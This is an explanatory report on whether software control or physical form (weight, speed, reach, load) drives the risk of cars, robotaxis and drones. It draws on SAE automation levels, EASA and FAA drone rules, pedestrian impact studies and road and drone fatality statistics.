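# Autonomy and physical form as sources of risk in cars, driverless cars and drones

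## The two claims and the terms they need

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft or other machine that travels under software control, with no human ready to take over. Robotaxis, which are taxis without a driver, already carry passengers in several cities. Some drones, which are aircraft with no pilot on board, can also fly without one on the ground. People who argue about the danger of autonomous vehicles tend to take one of two positions. Some hold that a vehicle, whether a car or a drone, becomes a new kind of risk once no human controls it. Others reply that ordinary vehicles already kill more than a million people a year, and that software control adds no danger on that scale. No single author has contrasted the two positions in quite this form, but each draws on published arguments.

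### The two arguments

A general version of the first position comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the more control a user hands to a system, the more risks to people arise. One of their examples is a false alarm, which they date to 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and only people cross-checking the different warning systems found out that there was no attack. Applied to vehicles, the strongest form of the autonomy claim runs as follows:

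1. A human in control of a vehicle can notice a danger that nobody planned for and act before it hurts anyone.
2. An autonomous vehicle has no such human, so an error in its software can run on until it does harm.
3. Copies of the same software can repeat the error in many vehicles, and a person who wants to do harm can send such a vehicle without going along or steering it.
4. None of this depends on the vehicle's size, weight or way of moving.
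5. Therefore a vehicle becomes a different kind of risk when it acts without a human in control, whatever its shape.

Mitchell and colleagues offer only an analogy in support of the claim that risk rises as control passes to software. Their subject is AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks for a user, and they mention driverless cars and autonomous weapons as background. By "fully autonomous" they mean a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, an ability a robotaxi doesn't need to be driverless. They sorted what companies, researchers and journalists had written about agents by the values at stake, and found benefits as well as risks that grow with autonomy. Because they did not count accidents, their work gives a reason to suspect that the claim is true but doesn't show how much risk rises.

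The second position has a clear spokesman in Braun (2018), in *Instead of asking whether we need self-driving vehicles*. He was writing a few weeks after an Uber test car running in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian with a bicycle, in Tempe, Arizona. What killed her, in his view, was a car: roughly two tons of steel and glass, moving at speed. He set her death, which made headlines, against the nearly 1.3 million road deaths a year at that time, most of which did not. The strongest form of the ordinary-vehicle claim is this:

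1. A vehicle injures people through its weight, its speed, its load and its ability to reach them.
2. Those properties stay the same whether a human or software steers.
3. Vehicles with human drivers already kill more than a million people a year.
4. A change in who steers matters only by the amount of harm it adds or removes.
5. Software takes over from drivers who make mistakes of their own, so any harm it adds is small next to the existing toll, and it may even remove some.
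6. Therefore autonomy adds nothing comparable to the danger that ordinary vehicles already pose.

Braun stopped short of that conclusion. He thought cars would still kill people when software drove them, though perhaps less often, and he wanted governments to ask whether cities need cars at all.

The two arguments are partly compatible, since someone can accept both that weight and speed cause injuries and that nobody aboard a robotaxi can grab the wheel. One remaining disagreement is over whether only the amount of harm matters, or whether harm that is intended or strikes many people at once needs separate treatment. The other is factual and concerns how often human drivers and pilots prevent harm by stepping in, and how often software crashes the vehicle when it replaces them.

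### Form and control

A vehicle has a physical form (its size, weight, speed, load and way of moving) and a person or system that controls it. Combining two physical forms with two kinds of controller gives four cases.

| | Human in control | Software in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Car** | Human-driven car | Robotaxi |
| **Drone** | Piloted drone | Autonomous drone |

Vehicles in the same row differ only in control, and those in the same column differ only in form. The ordinary car and the autonomous drone, which are the pair usually compared, differ in both, so comparing them cannot show which of the two accounts for a difference in risk.

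Suppose that, on a common scale of harm, a human-driven car scores 10, a robotaxi 6, a piloted drone 1 and an autonomous drone 2. Software lowers the score by 4 for cars but doubles it for drones. Comparing the human-driven car with the autonomous drone gives only a fall of 8, which makes autonomy look harmless and can't be used to measure its effect in drones. Software need not have the same effect in cars and drones, because the driver it replaces in a car sits inside the vehicle, whereas a drone's pilot was never on board.

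A comparison across a row isolates the effect of autonomy only if everything else stays the same. Lisinska (2021) points out in *Autonomous vehicles*, a review of policy on cars, ships and drones, that drones range from small devices to large aircraft. Comparing a small piloted drone with a large autonomous one would therefore change form as well as autonomy. Place and weather must also match, so a robotaxi that keeps to certain streets in good weather should be compared with human drivers on the same streets in the same weather.

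### Degrees of automation

The table's two columns are also a simplification, because humans and software can share the driving. The usual scale for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association. It sorts driving features into six levels according to how the human and the software divide the driving.

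| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot cope | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | No set limits |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 2 | Partial | System | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Human | Set conditions |
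| 4 | High | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

The "set conditions" are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the maker designed the feature. Engineers call them its operational design domain.

In this report, a vehicle is autonomous if it chooses its own actions while operating and does not rely on a human to take over in time. Levels 4 and 5 meet this definition. If a Level 4 system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it must bring the car to a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance in the everyday sense, in which software steers or brakes and a human must watch and stay responsible. (SAE International uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1 and calls the two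 levels together "driver support".) At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take the wheel when the system signals, so the car is not autonomous in this sense.

Laws can define autonomy differently. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 3 car could meet that test, since its user does not have to supervise. The car that killed Herzberg would fail it, because Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. SAE International classifies a feature by its design, so a system that its maker intends for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Whether the car that killed Herzberg was autonomous therefore depends on the definition. Braun's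 question about whether the driver or the car killed her leaves out the human in the seat.

The levels record the role a person is meant to play, whatever that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead still counts as the driver. The levels don't measure danger or skill, though they are easy to misread that way. SAE International states that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on an open road in bad weather has a much harder driving task.

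### What autonomy is not

Lisinska found that writers often use "autonomy" and "automation" interchangeably. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates them for drones. According to EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), an automatic drone flies a route that its operator fixed before take-off, and a remote pilot must step in if something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone has to cope with the unforeseen without a pilot. EU rules allow automatic drones in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation, but bar autonomous drones of any size from it. EASA's reason is that autonomous drones need more checking of their technical compliance than the open category provides for. The rule does not by itself establish the autonomy claim, because a drone can be hard to check without being more dangerous.

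EASA's *Types of drone the Regulation refers to* uses the term "unmanned aircraft" both for machines that fly autonomously and for machines that a pilot steers from the ground, so an aircraft with no pilot on board may still be under human control. For cars, SAE International distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time, which SAE does not count as driving automation, whereas a remote assistant only gives advice. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car stops before an object that looks too large to drive over, and a person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car remains autonomous because it does all the driving.

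An internet connection does not make a vehicle autonomous either. Plenty of cars with human drivers have one, and a driverless car could in principle work without one. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it obscures this distinction, and calls a system "cooperative" if it depends on outside communication for important functions. The distinction matters for the autonomy claim because some dangers that people attribute to autonomy, such as a hacker reaching thousands of cars at once, may come from the connection.

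### What risk means

In ordinary speech a risk can be a bad outcome or the chance of one. Engineers combine the two. The definition in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the EU's method for assessing drone flights, is the frequency of an occurrence together with its severity. For several kinds of event, the sum is

risk = (frequency₁ × severity₁) + (frequency₂ × severity₂) + …

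where each frequency is a number of events per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or hours flown. For road traffic in the United States the common measure is the fatality rate, the number of deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled. For drones EASA counts deaths per flight hour, and its target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million hours.

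Regulators took that target from crewed aviation, reasoning that drones should put bystanders in no more danger than the aircraft people already accept. This reasoning relies on a base rate, which is how often a harm already happens, per unit of exposure, before the change in question. The ordinary-vehicle claim also relies on a base rate, or should. A yearly total of deaths is not a base rate, because it depends on how much people drive, and comparing against it makes almost anything rare look safe. For example, if a new type of vehicle were a hundred times as deadly per mile as ordinary cars but covered only one mile for every million they cover, it would cause only one death for every 10,000 they cause.

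Rates have a limitation too, because they don't show how deaths are spread over time. For example, two fleets of 1,000 vehicles could each average one death a year. In the first, each vehicle independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone in a given year, so a year with ten or more deaths would come about once in nine million years. In the second, all the vehicles share a fault that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing itself in a given year, and when it does, every vehicle kills one person. That fleet would average 999 years without a death for every year with 1,000 deaths. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* credits Kaplan and Garrick (1981) with a more general definition that distinguishes these two cases. It treats risk as a whole set of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence, rather than as a single figure.

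Intentional harm is harder to predict from past records than accidents, which happen at a fairly steady rate. An attacker picks the time and the target, and may do so precisely because nobody has tried it before, so a low base rate is much less reassuring. EASA keeps both problems out of its main calculation. It recommends assessing common-cause failures separately when many drones fly together, as in a light show, and it excludes security from the method altogether. The target of one death per million hours therefore applies only to accidents, and mostly to those that happen separately.

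### Scoring autonomy and damage apart

All of this assumes that autonomy and the extent of possible damage are separate, but some schemes combine them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy much as above, as the ability of a system to carry out decisions without human oversight. But its scale for AI agents measures both oversight and impact, so a system that can do more damage counts as more autonomous. A scale like that can't separate the danger that comes from a vehicle's form from the danger that comes from its autonomy, because the autonomy score already includes possible damage.

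*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates AI agents from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. Software that only advises a human decision-maker gets 1 for autonomy and 2 for blast radius. Self-directed software agents get 3 and 2, and machines such as driverless cars get 3 for both. A single 3 on any dimension puts a system in the top risk tier, so that averaging cannot hide one serious danger. The scores are the authors' illustrative judgments about typical systems, and blast radius tracks how widely harm could spread more than how badly it would hurt any one person. Still, they are enough to show that autonomy and blast radius can vary separately. Putting a human back at the wheel of a driverless car would lower its autonomy score without changing the car's weight.

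## How weight, speed and reach set the harm a vehicle can do

Physical form is most clearly a source of risk at the moment of impact. A pedestrian's injuries then depend on the vehicle's weight, its speed and which part of it hits them, regardless of whether a human or software was steering.

### Kinetic energy

Kinetic energy is the energy an object has because it is moving. In a crash it goes into bending metal, breaking bones and throwing things aside. For a mass *m* in kilograms and a speed *v* in metres per second, the energy in joules is

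E = ½ × m × v²

A 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has about 193,000 joules of kinetic energy. A 1 kg drone at 15 m/s has about 113 joules, some 1,700 times less. Nearly all of that difference comes from weight, since the two speeds are similar, and neither figure depends on whether a person or software is in control.

The factor of 1,700 overstates the difference for a person who gets hit, however. A car that strikes a 75 kg pedestrian hardly slows down, so it keeps most of its energy. If car and pedestrian move on together at the same speed after the impact, the energy that goes into damaging the two of them is

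½ × (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. That comes to about 7,000 joules for the car and 111 for the drone, which makes the car's impact about 63 times as energetic. Doubling the car's weight would add only about 2% to its figure, because the car already far outweighs the pedestrian, while doubling its speed would multiply the figure by four. The car also has 93% of its energy left and can go on to hit other people, whereas the drone has spent almost everything on the first.

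### Pedestrians and impact speed

Energy is only a rough guide to injury. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, a 2013 study by Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, used data on 422 pedestrians whom a car, van, SUV or light truck struck in the United States between 1994 and 1998. The average risk of death was 10% at an impact speed of 39 km/h, 25% at 52 km/h, 50% at 65 km/h, 75% at 77 km/h and 90% at 88 km/h. Between 39 and 65 km/h, the vehicle's energy nearly triples, but the risk of death rises fivefold. The risk also rose with age, and a 70-year-old faced about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck 19 km/h faster.

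The vehicles in the sample are now old, so the exact percentages may differ for today's cars. Humans drove all of them, but Tefft's figures relate injury to impact speed, so they should roughly hold for a robotaxi of similar shape.

A vehicle's form sets how much harm it does at a given speed, but the driver, whether human or software, affects the speed at impact. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts within one second stops just in time. One who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. Software that brakes sooner than a human would make some crashes milder and prevent others, while software that fails to recognise a pedestrian would make some crashes worse and cause others.

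### Limits on weight and impact in the United States

US rules for flying small drones over people rely heavily on the drone's physical form. *Operations Over Human Beings*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), sorts these flights into four categories.

| Category | What the drone must satisfy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 g), with everything on board |
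| 2 | Injures less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) |
| 3 | Injures less severely than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate that allows flight over people |

A 1 kg weight has 15 joules of energy after falling 1.5 metres and 34 joules after falling about 3.5 metres. Drones in the first three categories must also have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. Category 3 drones may not fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over other people at a closed site where everyone knows about the drone. Elsewhere, they may pass over people but may stay overhead only if those below are under cover or taking part in the flight.

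The 1 kg drone at 15 m/s has more than seven times the kinetic energy set as the Category 2 limit and more than three times that set for Category 3. It might still qualify, because the limits concern injury, and a drone that flexes or breaks apart on impact transfers less of its energy than a rigid object would. By the formula for a shared impact, a 2,000 kg car would have to travel below about 2 km/h to stay under the Category 2 limit. Cars are not held to such a standard, even though people walk within a metre or two of moving traffic every day.

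None of these thresholds depends on how much automation is on board. But the rules assign operating duties to a "remote pilot in command", which presupposes that a human is in charge.

### One drone in the SORA table

The European method for assessing riskier drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), also factors in the number of people below. The target of one death on the ground per million flight hours comes from SORA. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method, and EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) brought the current version, 2.5, into European guidance.

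An operator first looks up the drone's ground risk class in a table that appears in both JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) and the European guidance. Each column covers drones up to a given size (wingspan, for example) and top speed.

| People per km² | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
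| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

A delivery drone that measures 0.9 metres between its outermost blade tips and has a top speed of 20 m/s fits the first column. A suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre falls in the row for under 5,000, so the drone's class there is 5. Over a city centre with 30,000 people per square kilometre the class would be 6, and over a closed test range it would be 1. If the same drone had a top speed of 30 m/s, it would move to the second column and be in class 6 over the suburb. Flying it more slowly doesn't change the class at this stage because, as EASA points out, nobody can guarantee the lower speed once the operator has lost control of the drone.

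Operators take the population figure from a map, using the figure for the most crowded part of the area at risk. *SORA 2.5*, from Finland's transport regulator Traficom, requires them to use official statistics that divide the country into squares one kilometre across, or 250 metres across if they pay for the finer data.

The operator can then lower the class by one if the drone would not break through an ordinary house and most of the people below are indoors. A parachute can lower it by one more if tests or flight data support the claim that it softens the impact. The delivery drone would then be in class 3. A drone of 250 g or less with a top speed of 25 m/s or less starts in class 1 wherever it flies, although EASA makes an exception for crowds. Otherwise the table uses size and speed as proxies for weight.

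Each step on the scale usually means a roughly tenfold change in risk. The final class and a separate rating for collisions in the air together place the flight at one of six levels of assurance. At the lowest three levels, EASA lets national authorities accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. At the fourth, EASA verifies the design itself. At the top two, the drone needs a type certificate, which is a formal approval of the whole design.

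Nothing in the table depends on who or what is flying. JARUS designed the method for all levels of automation, and EASA accepts that some highly automated drones may leave a remote pilot no way to intervene. Control enters the calculation elsewhere, as the number of times an operator loses it:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control

Suppose the delivery drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres when it crashes. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, such an area contains 0.03 people on average. To keep deaths below one per million hours, the operator would have to keep losses of control below one per 30,000 hours. Over the city centre, where the population is ten times as dense, the limit would be one per 300,000 hours. The drone's form and where it flies determine the average number of deaths per crash, and therefore how reliable its control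 has to be. The table does not show whether software or a pilot can achieve that reliability.

Human oversight still lowers the risk ratings somewhat. An operator who watches the ground during the flight can reduce the ground risk class by one point. JARUS also lowers the rating for air collisions by one class if the pilot can see the drone or has an observer alongside, because the crew can then spot other aircraft. The table is a model built on cautious assumptions. It shows how aviation authorities reason about danger and does not record how many people drones have killed.

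### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The American rules for longer drone flights are not yet settled. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule that would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House was still reviewing the rule, four days before the deadline in US law for a final version.

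The proposal would allow drones much larger than the delivery drone, weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). At 91 km/h, a drone of that weight would carry as much kinetic energy as the 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h. The word "drone" is therefore a poor description of physical form, and the claim that drones are harmless next to cars holds only for small ones.

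FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes proposed rules under which lower-risk services, such as parcel delivery, would need a permit, and operators with bigger, heavier, faster or more numerous drones would need a more demanding certificate. Limits would tighten across five categories of increasing population density, and flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts would remain prohibited.

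European and American regulators agree far more about the importance of weight, speed and crowds than about autonomy. European rules keep autonomous drones out of the low-risk category, whereas the FAA's proposal would come close to requiring a high degree of automation. Flight coordinators would give high-level commands to an automated system and would not steer. Industry groups complained that this in effect rules out flying by hand, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FAA argued that the people supervising these flights need no pilot's certificate, because with greater autonomy "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules part 108 explained*, 2025).

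### Reach and load

The harm a vehicle can do depends on where it can go as well as on its energy. A car mostly stays on roads, and a kerb, wall or flight of steps will often stop it. A drone can cross a fence, reach a balcony or come down in the middle of a crowd. Height also adds energy. At 120 metres, the usual ceiling for low-risk flights in Europe, a 1 kg drone has about 1,180 joules of potential energy, about ten times its kinetic energy in level flight at 15 m/s. In a fall, it would lose much of that energy to air resistance, but not all.

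Unlike a car, a drone can also collide with an aircraft in flight, and most of the energy then comes from the aircraft. If a light plane flying at 70 m/s hits a hovering 1 kg drone, the impact involves about 2,450 joules and puts everyone on the plane at risk. JARUS therefore sets a separate target for collisions with crewed aircraft of fewer than one in 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one in a billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Ryan reports that the proposed Part 108 would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on that part of the rule.

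A drone can cause harm without hitting anything. EASA's *Drones (UAS)*, a collection of answers for drone users, treats the driver of a car beneath a drone as a person at risk, because seeing the drone could distract the driver and cause a crash.

The load can matter more than anything else. By the usual convention, a kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, roughly 22 times the kinetic energy of the car and 37,000 times that of the small drone. A drone carrying that kilogram would still look harmless if judged only by its size and speed. Partly for this reason, JARUS leaves dangerous goods, such as explosives, weapons and hazardous medical samples, out of its method. In Europe, EASA puts flights whose dangerous goods pose a high risk to bystanders in the "certified" category, which has the strictest rules. Armed drones are the extreme case, but a leaking medical sample could also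 do harm unrelated to the speed of the crash.

These examples count against judging a vehicle by weight and speed alone, but they don't show that autonomy is what matters, because reach and load are also parts of physical form. But reach does depend partly on control. A pilot who has to keep a drone in sight can't send it far, and one steering by radio loses control when the signal fails. Software that can fly the drone without a pilot watching it or a radio link removes both limits, so the same airframe can reach more people.

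### How autonomy changes form

The ordinary-vehicle claim also assumes that a vehicle's weight and speed stay the same when software takes over. This holds when someone installs the software in an existing car, but vehicles that companies design later could differ, because much of a car is there for the people inside it. A driver needs a seat, a windscreen, controls and a strong shell.

A small drone can weigh 1 kg only because its pilot stays on the ground, which also means that a crash can't hurt anyone on board. Remote control was enough to make this possible for aircraft. Steering from a distance is harder to do safely on the road, but autonomy could bring a similar change there. In 2020 the US road safety regulator exempted a delivery vehicle made by the robotics company Nuro from rules on mirrors and windscreens because it had no room for a driver or passengers. Its top speed was 25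 mph (40 km/h), close to the speed at which Tefft found a 10% risk of death for struck pedestrians.

Removing the driver can also increase the harm vehicles can do. A company that no longer pays drivers may run more vehicles, or heavier ones, and the weight limit proposed in the United States would allow drones of up to 600 kg. Taking out the steering wheel and pedals, as Tesla did in designing its Cybercab, does not make a car less harmful in a crash, and it means a passenger cannot take over the driving.

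It is harder to say what autonomy does to risk when it also changes which vehicle is used. Suppose a human-driven delivery car has one crash per million miles, and each crash does 10 units of harm. Software driving the same car has 1.5 crashes per million miles, so the harm rises from 10 to 15. If the company then replaces the car with a small driverless cart that crashes as often as the software-driven car but does only 1 unit of harm each time, the harm falls to 1.5. If the cart would not have existed without autonomy, then autonomy has made crashes 50% more common but cut the harm by 85%. Someone deciding whether to put software into an existing car needs the first comparison, while a city deciding whether to let carts replace delivery cars needs the second.

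## Road deaths and the claim that ordinary vehicles are already as dangerous

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Humans were driving nearly all the vehicles. The claim that autonomy adds little to the danger of ordinary vehicles is based largely on this number.

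### The current toll

More than half of the people who died were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and motorcyclists alone made up nearly a third. A motorcycle weighs far less than a car but leaves its rider exposed, so part of the toll comes from physical form, which software in cars would not change. The world added more than a billion motor vehicles between 2011 and 2025, yet WHO's death rate per head of population fell by 21%.

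The United States has more detailed figures because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, relates deaths to distance driven. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died that year, a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. That is about one death every 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover that distance. Only 2014 had a lower rate, at 1.08.

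NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* reports an estimated 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 17,175 and 1.05 a year earlier. These half-year rates aren't comparable with the 1.10 for all of 2025, because the second half of the year is usually deadlier. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

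The National Safety Council, a nonprofit safety group, publishes higher totals. Its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports 18,460 deaths for the same six months, or 1.12 per 100 million miles. According to the Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates*, NHTSA includes only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The Council includes people who die within a year, which adds 800 to 1,000 deaths annually, although its 2026 release gives the limit as 100 days. It also counts crashes in driveways, in parking lots and on private roads, which add another 900 to 1,900 deaths annually. Over six months, these differences account for 850 to 1,450 of the 1,710 deaths separating the two totals.

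Some of the rest may be estimation error. According to the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, its first estimate for early 2024 was 3.1% above the final count, and its estimate for early 2025 was 0.7% below the provisional one. These differences don't change the broad picture, but anyone comparing a robotaxi company's record with human driving should count deaths by the same rules for both.

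### From the toll to the claim

Braun argued that a car, not autonomous technology, killed Elaine Herzberg. He thought autonomous electric vehicles might reduce road deaths and pollution while leaving other problems untouched, including unequal access to transport and cars' use of urban space, which he put at a third. He gave the speed of the car that hit her as a little over 40 km/h, but it was close to 40 mph (about 63 km/h). This strengthens his point about the danger of heavy, fast objects, because by Tefft's figures a pedestrian's average risk of death is around 10% at the lower speed and nearly 50% at the higher one.

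The yearly toll is the right number for Braun's purpose, which was to make governments reconsider the car, because it measures part of the harm of having cars at all. Human-driven vehicles kill more than a million people a year, and driverless cars have killed very few, but it doesn't follow from these facts that a change of driver can hardly matter, which is the conclusion drawn in the ordinary-vehicle claim.

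### Totals and rates

Yearly totals of road deaths can hide changes in how dangerous driving is, because they also depend on how much people drive. In 2020, US road deaths rose by 7%, from 36,355 to 39,007. People drove much less during the pandemic, so deaths per 100 million miles rose by more, 21%, from 1.11 to 1.34.

Driverless cars still cover so few miles that their total deaths are an even worse measure of how dangerous they are. A robotaxi fleet five times as deadly per mile as the average human driver would kill about 11 people over 200 million miles, which looks negligible beside 36,640 deaths.

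A robotaxi service's death rate has to be compared with the rate where it operates, because rates vary widely by state. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 there were 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts, 1.11 in California, 1.50 in Arizona and 1.52 in Mississippi. A service with a rate of 1.0 would be safer than the national average, but in Massachusetts its rate would be about 75% higher than the state's.

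### Accidents and intended harm

The National Safety Council excludes intentional deaths from its count of road deaths, so people killed by a driver who steers into a crowd on purpose are left out. If autonomy made such attacks easier, the count could stay the same. At best, then, the count supports the claim that ordinary vehicles are already as dangerous only as far as accidents are concerned.

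Some accidents involve choices that software would not make. According to the National Safety Council, 30% of US traffic deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% involved speeding, with some deaths in both groups. These drivers rarely meant to hurt anyone. Software doesn't drink, and its makers can program it to obey speed limits, although they could also let it keep up with faster traffic. These deaths are a good reason to expect that autonomy could save lives rather than make no difference.

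### A level of risk and a change in it

The toll describes a level of risk: how many people die with humans driving. Whether autonomy matters depends on how much the level changes when software drives instead. If *r* is the software's fatality rate divided by the human rate, and the number of miles stays the same, then

change in deaths = miles driven × human fatality rate × (*r* − 1)

Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. If software had driven all of them, the results would have been as follows.

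| Software's rate compared with human drivers | Deaths in the year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 18,320 | 18,320 fewer |
| 10% lower | 32,976 | 3,664 fewer |
| The same | 36,640 | None |
| 10% higher | 40,304 | 3,664 more |
| Double | 73,280 | 36,640 more |

The formula multiplies by the human fatality rate, so a high rate makes the quality of the driver matter more. Doubling the current rate would add 36,640 deaths a year. If human drivers were a hundred times safer, there would be about 366 deaths a year, and doubling the rate would add about 366 more. The fact that cars already kill a great many people therefore supports nearly the opposite of the ordinary-vehicle claim.

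A defender of the ordinary-vehicle claim could reply that software faults need not multiply the existing death rate. Some might instead add a fixed number of deaths per mile, however well or badly humans drive. One extra death per billion miles would mean about 3,300 more deaths a year across all US driving, or 9% of the present toll. That increase is small relative to the toll, which would make it harder to notice, and in this case the claim has a point. But 3,300 more people would still die each year, and that number would be the same if human drivers killed nobody.

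The formula also holds mileage constant, which may be unrealistic. Cheap rides, empty cars on their way to the next passenger and trips by people who cannot drive could all add miles. If software halved the fatality rate per mile but driving grew by 20%, deaths would fall to about 22,000 instead of 18,320. If it lowered the rate by only 10%, the same growth in driving would raise deaths by 8%, or about 2,900 a year, even though each mile had become safer. Judging whether the software saves lives therefore requires total deaths as well as the rate per mile.

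A high rate of road deaths can also be an argument for introducing autonomous cars early. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, and above all on the cars being safer at the start. If the companies have misjudged that, even a small percentage increase in risk could cause many extra deaths, because the existing death rate is already high.

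### Drone deaths and missing flight hours

Civil drones have caused very few known deaths. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) records one death and one serious injury in its member states in 2023, and neither in 2024. The death involved a model aircraft at a model-flying site. AVweb's *EU Air Accident Fatalities Declined in 2024* reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counted no drone deaths in either year. The two bodies may have used different definitions of a drone accident, and the numbers are so low that excluding one model aircraft brings the 2023 total to zero.

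EASA also lists 20 accidents and serious incidents in 2023 and 21 in 2024. Seven of the 2024 cases involved crewed aircraft, including a collision between a 250 g drone and a small aircraft about 100 metres above a Swiss lake. The aircraft suffered minor damage and flew on. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA publishes new data on serious drone accidents and incidents for 2023*, the true number of accidents is probably much higher, because operators of many drones have to report an accident only if it kills or seriously injures someone or involves a crewed aircraft.

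American records are even thinner. Brookings' *How to solve the problem of missing drone crash data*, a commentary from around 2021 by the drone researcher Faine Greenwood, describes a search of the federal accident database that found only five entries since 2008 for drones flying under the ordinary commercial rules. Britain, which requires reports of a much wider range of accidents, had published 19 in a single monthly bulletin. British investigators had also logged 16 accidents or incidents with one model, the DJI Matrice 210, in under two years, and warned that moisture could make pilots lose control of it. Greenwood found two public accounts of similar crashes in the United States, where police and rescue services commonly used the same model. American drones are unlikely to cope better with rain, so other crashes there probably went unreported. Greenwood knew of no case at the time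 in which a small drone crash had killed someone. A death is much harder to overlook than a broken drone, so the low death count is more trustworthy than the low crash count.

None of these sources gives the total hours flown by civil drones, so they can't be used to calculate a fatality rate. Americans had registered about 800,000 drones by October 2024, according to Gorucu and Ampatzidis in *Drone Injuries and Safety Recommendations*, but that figure doesn't show how often the drones fly. Nagle (2025), in *A rule for the future*, says her company, the drone operator Wing, has made more than 600,000 deliveries worldwide. If each took ten minutes in the air, that would be 100,000 flight hours. EASA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and a fleet exactly at that limit would kill an average of 0.1 people in 100,000 hours. Even a fleet ten times as deadly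 would have about a 37% chance of killing nobody in that time, so 100,000 hours without a death would be only weak evidence that a fleet met the target.

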